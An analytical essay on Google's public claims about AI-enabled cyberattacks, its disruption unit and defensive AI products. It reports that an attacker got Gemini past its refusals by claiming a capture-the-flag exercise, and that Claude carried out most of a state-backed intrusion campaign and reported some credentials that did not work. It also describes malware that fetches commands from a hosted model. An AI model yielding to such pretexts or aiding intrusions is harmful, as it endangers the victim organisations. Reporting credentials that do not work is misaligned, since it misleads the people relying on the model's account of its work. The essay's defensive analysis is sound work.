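The slogan in Google's announcement, "The era of autonomous attacks has arrived", is fair if "autonomous" means that software can run an intrusion unattended, but it would be wrong to conclude that an AI system decided to attack French websites. The announcement, *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (Google, 2026), also advertised Google AI Threat Defense, a product that uses Gemini against such attacks. In January 2025 Google had a commercial reason to play down what attackers could do with its AI. By November 2026 it had a commercial reason to emphasize what they could do with AI in general.

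### What others have found

In November 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people made the important decisions. Some of the passwords Claude reported obtaining did not work.

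Anthropic's account supports GTIG's later reports because it comes from a company with different data and describes a similar reduction in human labor. It also shows that, within the same year, a state-backed group had moved well beyond the uses described in the January study. However, Anthropic, like Google, was reporting on its own product.

Anthropic has also developed a way to rate risky accounts that addresses the problem of beginners. Claude grades a user's technical sophistication based on how much expertise the activity requires and how skilled the user appears to be. A large gap between the two would suggest that AI is supplying an ability the user lacks. GTIG's division between productivity gains and novel capabilities does not account for that gap.

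According to Matthews, Hultquist said in Google's statement about the November report that attackers were still mostly going after known, unfixed flaws, but much faster and on a larger scale. Even without new methods, such attacks are a danger to organizations that cannot install fixes quickly enough. In August 2026 attackers exploited two flaws in PaperCut, a widely used program for managing printers. Security researchers using AI had working exploits within a day of the flaws' disclosure. Four days after the disclosure, a campaign that the security company GreyNoise believes relied on AI-built exploits began hitting hundreds of organizations. In one of them, according to Riley, the attackers took control of the network's administrator account within minutes of first gaining access.

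## What Joyce and Hultquist have said in public

Neither Joyce nor Hultquist seems to have commented publicly when the January 2025 study came out. Lazzaro's Fortune article the next day quoted the study but neither leader. Joyce defended the findings under her own name three months later. Hultquist's signed column on AI misuse appeared in February 2026, when the findings were already more worrying, so part of the difference in tone between Joyce and Hultquist comes from timing.

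### Joyce on how attackers use AI

In her April 2025 column, adapted from a keynote at that year's RSA conference, Joyce argued that much of the discussion of AI attacks felt "overly alarmist". She based this on the Gemini data, which showed hackers doing familiar things more efficiently. She thought security teams were paying too much attention to speculation and stories about single incidents, and wanted them to use data to set priorities.

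The Gemini data could not settle that argument. ITPro's *RSAC Conference day two* reports that on the day of Joyce's keynote, John Flynn of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, told the conference that most hostile work with AI would probably happen on models the attackers ran or customized themselves. If so, Google would see the routine requests and miss the serious ones. Joyce also described Big Sleep, a Google AI agent that had found a previously unknown, exploitable flaw in widely used software. She had not yet seen attackers use AI to do this. About a year later, GTIG reported the first zero-day exploit it believed criminals had developed with AI.

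By November 5, 2025, her position had changed. In *Recent advances in how threat actors use AI tools*, Joyce (2025) wrote that attackers had moved "beyond using AI solely for productivity gains" and were trying out AI-enabled malware in real operations. Her main example was PROMPTSTEAL, which the Russian group APT28 was using in June. Disguised as an image generator, the program queried an AI model for commands to collect and copy out the victim's documents.

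Joyce also described an attacker who asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system the attacker had already broken into. Gemini refused at first, but gave useful information after the attacker claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag exercise, a legal hacking competition. The same excuse worked for several weeks. In January, GTIG had reported only failed attempts to get past Gemini's safeguards.

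After each finding, Joyce described Google's response. Google disabled the attackers' accounts and other assets, and DeepMind used the cases to strengthen Gemini and the classifiers that screen for misuse. She gave no figures on how well the improved safeguards worked. They could not have stopped PROMPTSTEAL, because it got its commands from a model on Hugging Face, a platform for open AI models. Joyce acknowledged that there were "no direct mitigations" against criminals who build their own AI tools.

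In an April 2026 interview with Mitchell (2026), *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats*, Joyce said that attackers used to stop for days or weeks in the middle of a break-in to work out their next step, and that some now asked an AI system as they went. She said fully agentic attacks on a mass scale were not yet common, but she expected them "very, very soon". She advised installing fixes quickly, because AI tools were getting better at scanning for systems that lacked them. GTIG's findings that September and November largely confirmed her forecast.

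### The disruption unit

Joyce has also argued that companies should attack the services hackers depend on before the next break-in. She announced a Google "disruption unit" at a Washington policy conference in late August 2025, and CyberScoop's *Google previews cyber ‘disruption unit’* quotes her as looking for "legal and ethical disruption". The unit formally launched in March 2026. According to Washington Technology's *Google launches threat disruption unit, stops short of calling it ‘offensive’* (2026), her reason was that private companies run the infrastructure hackers abuse and can sometimes do things governments can't. Hultquist told reporters the aim was to deny attackers the resources they need. Charley Snyder leads the work, according to The Defender's Advantage Podcast's *Google's Disruption Mission*.

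The action against IPIDEA in January 2026 is the best-documented example. IPIDEA sold access to a "residential proxy" network, which passes a customer's traffic through ordinary people's phones and computers so that it appears to come from a home. It got some of those devices by paying app developers to include its software, usually without the device owners' knowledge. *Google's Cyber Disruption Unit Kicks Its First Goal* (Uren, 2026) reports that Google saw more than 550 hacking and propaganda groups use the network in one week.

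Google identified over 600 Android apps and more than 3,000 Windows programs that seemed to connect to IPIDEA, and gave technical details to other platform companies and the police. It also obtained court orders to take down the web domains that IPIDEA used to control and advertise the network. Joyce later told Mitchell that partners had seen a 90 percent drop in the number of devices carrying the network's traffic.

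US law forbids a company from breaking into an attacker's computers, even in retaliation. Some members of Congress want to license firms to do it, through modern "letters of marque" like those once given to privateers. Joyce said the unit would not be "hacking back". The White House's cyber director, Sean Cairncross, has also said he doesn't want companies hacking on the government's behalf.

A company has more freedom with its own products. *Google Sharpens Its Cyber Knife* (Uren, 2025) describes how the security firm Sophos discovered in 2020 that hackers were using its firewalls to develop attacks. Sophos secretly installed software on those devices to watch the hackers, relying partly on its license agreements. Uren suggests that Google could change its terms of service to allow something similar. Joyce's public descriptions of the unit do not include monitoring of this kind.

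Sezaneh Seymour, who wrote a think-tank report on civil takedowns, told Uren that criminals move in seconds while "the legal process can take months". The AI-run credential theft that GTIG described in September 2026 took less than six hours, so no court order could have interrupted it. Lawsuits work better against long-lived services that many attackers share, such as IPIDEA.

The results may not last, either. After Google sued the operators of Glupteba, a network of hijacked computers, the number of infected machines fell by 78 percent in a year. But Google's *A ruling in our legal case against the Glupteba botnet* also acknowledges that the operators resumed work on other companies' platforms and on internet-connected devices. The drop in IPIDEA's devices has the same limitation, because attackers could have moved to another proxy service. At the conference where Joyce announced the unit,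 Megan Stifel of the Institute for Security and Technology asked how anyone would know whether disruption was working. Neither percentage is enough to tell, because both measure the drop in devices rather than attacks.

### Hultquist on AI agents

In *New AI threats report*, Hultquist (2026) named early experiments with AI agents as one of the most concerning developments GTIG had seen. His example was APT31, a group linked to China that was using agents to automate research on its targets. He was also concerned about attempts to copy commercial AI models, and advised companies that offer AI models as a service to watch for signs of such attempts. GTIG's unsigned report that month attributed the copying attempts to private companies and researchers, and Google had seen no direct attacks on frontier models by government-backed hackers.

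In September he went further, telling ITPro that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity" and that their operations had benefited. Assuming that all threat actors use AI is sensible for planning, though GTIG could not have checked whether they do. The claim that their operations had benefited is too broad, because GTIG's own reports include AI use that helped attackers little, such as DRAGONBRIDGE's videos with AI-generated presenters, which attracted few additional viewers.

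His November statement is the most important because it contains advice for defenders. He argued that attacks on known flaws had become so much faster and larger that defenders could not rely on manual work to keep up and would have to "embrace agentic defense", Mancini reports.

### Do faster attacks require AI agents in defense?

Hultquist's conclusion does not follow from the speed of attacks alone. If a flaw is known and the software's maker has published a fix, the defender needs to install the fix before the attack arrives. This takes time because the defender has to find the affected machines, test the update and get permission to take a system offline. An AI agent could speed up the searching and testing, but managers still have to give permission. Many programs can also update themselves without AI.

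The August 2026 attacks on PaperCut show roughly how quickly organizations need to fix flaws. The mass campaign began four days after the flaws became public, so an organization that fixed them within three days would have escaped it. Installing updates once a month is too slow for that, but people can work fast enough.

Hultquist has a better argument from scale. In March 2026 Mandiant's founder, Kevin Mandia, and two other security leaders, Alex Stamos and Morgan Adamski, said in Otto's *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (2026) that AI was finding flaws faster than anyone could fix them. A team that can install any one fix in three days may not keep up when ten times as many arrive. Zero-days have no fix yet, so the defender has to notice the break-in itself. In one of the PaperCut attacks, the intruders controlled the network's administrator account within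 minutes. Few human teams could react in that time, although a simple automatic rule that cuts off a suspicious machine might.

Other specialists put more trust in established security controls, which they think can largely contain the threat from AI agents, according to *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026). For example, limiting what each account can reach hinders both human and AI intruders. Defensive agents also carry risk, because an agent that can change a company's systems needs extensive access. It could do a lot of damage if it made a mistake or an attacker took control of it.

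Most of Google's published evidence that AI helps defenders is about how quickly analysts work. In April 2025 Joyce reported that Gemini let staff write incident summaries 51 percent faster, and that reviewers who did not know which summaries used AI rated the AI-assisted ones higher. These results don't show that customers suffer fewer break-ins.

A year later she told Mitchell that Gemini's analysis of criminal forums had "a 98% accuracy rate versus a 90% false positive rate" for older methods. These figures measure different things, and a single tool could have both. Suppose 20 posts out of 10,000 describe real threats, and a tool flags all 20 along with 180 harmless ones. It would classify about 98 percent of the posts correctly, yet 90 percent of its alerts would be false. Gemini may well be better than the older methods, but Google would have to report the same measure for both to show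 that.

Large organizations, at least, need more automation to defend against attacks of this speed and scale. The case that this automation must use AI agents is weaker, and Joyce's advice to install fixes quickly is better supported.

### Google's commercial interest

Google sells the defense that Hultquist recommends. In March 2026, *RSAC ’26* (deSouza, 2026) promoted Google's security products as "agentic AI defense" built on its threat intelligence. Google AI Threat Defense, which was advertised alongside Hultquist's November statement, combines Gemini with Mandiant's expertise and two other Google products. Google Cloud also sponsored an interview with him at the Black Hat security conference in August. The program notes in SC Media's *Outpacing the Adversary with AI Threat Defense* call for "machine-speed defense" and link to Google's product pages.

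Google's advice has also changed much less than its view of the threat. Joyce said in April 2025 that attackers were gaining little from AI, while Hultquist described much faster and larger attacks in November 2026, but both recommended that defenders adopt AI. Both recommendations could be right, because AI may help defenders whatever attackers do with it. But then the case for buying it has to rest on tests of the defensive tools, which GTIG's reports on attackers can't provide.

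A commercial motive might also lead Google to exaggerate the threat, but Joyce and Hultquist have generally used milder language than Google's unsigned texts.

| Date | Google's unsigned text | Joyce or Hultquist |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Attackers "are deploying novel AI-enabled malware" (Google) | Attackers are "experimenting with deploying" it (Joyce) |
| February 2026 | AI models are "essential tools" for state-backed hackers (Google) | Attackers "slowly incorporate AI" (Hultquist) |
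| November 2026 | "The era of autonomous attacks has arrived" (Mancini) | Most attackers lack "new groundbreaking methods" (Matthews) |

Joyce's column is inconsistent on this point, since it also describes a shift "from experimentation to wider takeup". Of the leaders' statements, Hultquist's September remark about all attackers most clearly goes beyond the findings.

### Could Google be liable?

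Ilia Kolochenko, who runs the security company ImmuniWeb, criticized the February 2026 report in SiliconANGLE's *Google warns attackers are wiring AI directly into live cyberattacks* (2026). He called it "poorly orchestrated PR" for Google's AI at a time when investors were losing interest, and argued that generative AI could speed up simple tasks but not carry out a whole sophisticated attack. The report had not claimed that it could, and described most AI use as help for human operators. GTIG's November findings have since made his view of what AI could do out of date.

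His second criticism was that Google might be setting "a legal trap for itself". He reasoned that if Google knows state-backed hackers use Gemini, it may be liable for the damage they cause, especially since better safeguards and customer checks would have been cheap. SiliconANGLE includes no reply from Google. Joyce's and Hultquist's columns suggest a partial one, since both describe Google disabling attackers' accounts and strengthening its models. It is unclear whether a court would accept that as reasonable care. The answer might depend on how quickly Google acted after it recognized an attacker.

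Kolochenko probably overestimates what customer checks could do. They might stop some hackers from opening accounts, but Matthews reports that criminals also steal genuine customers' access to paid AI services and resell it. Some break into companies' cloud accounts to run AI systems there, leaving victims with more than $100,000 in charges in a single day.

Liability based on what a company knows could also discourage it from looking for misuse. Google learned of much of this misuse by searching for known hackers among Gemini's users, and chose to publish the results. If a court treated those reports as admissions, other AI companies would have a reason to investigate less or keep their findings private.
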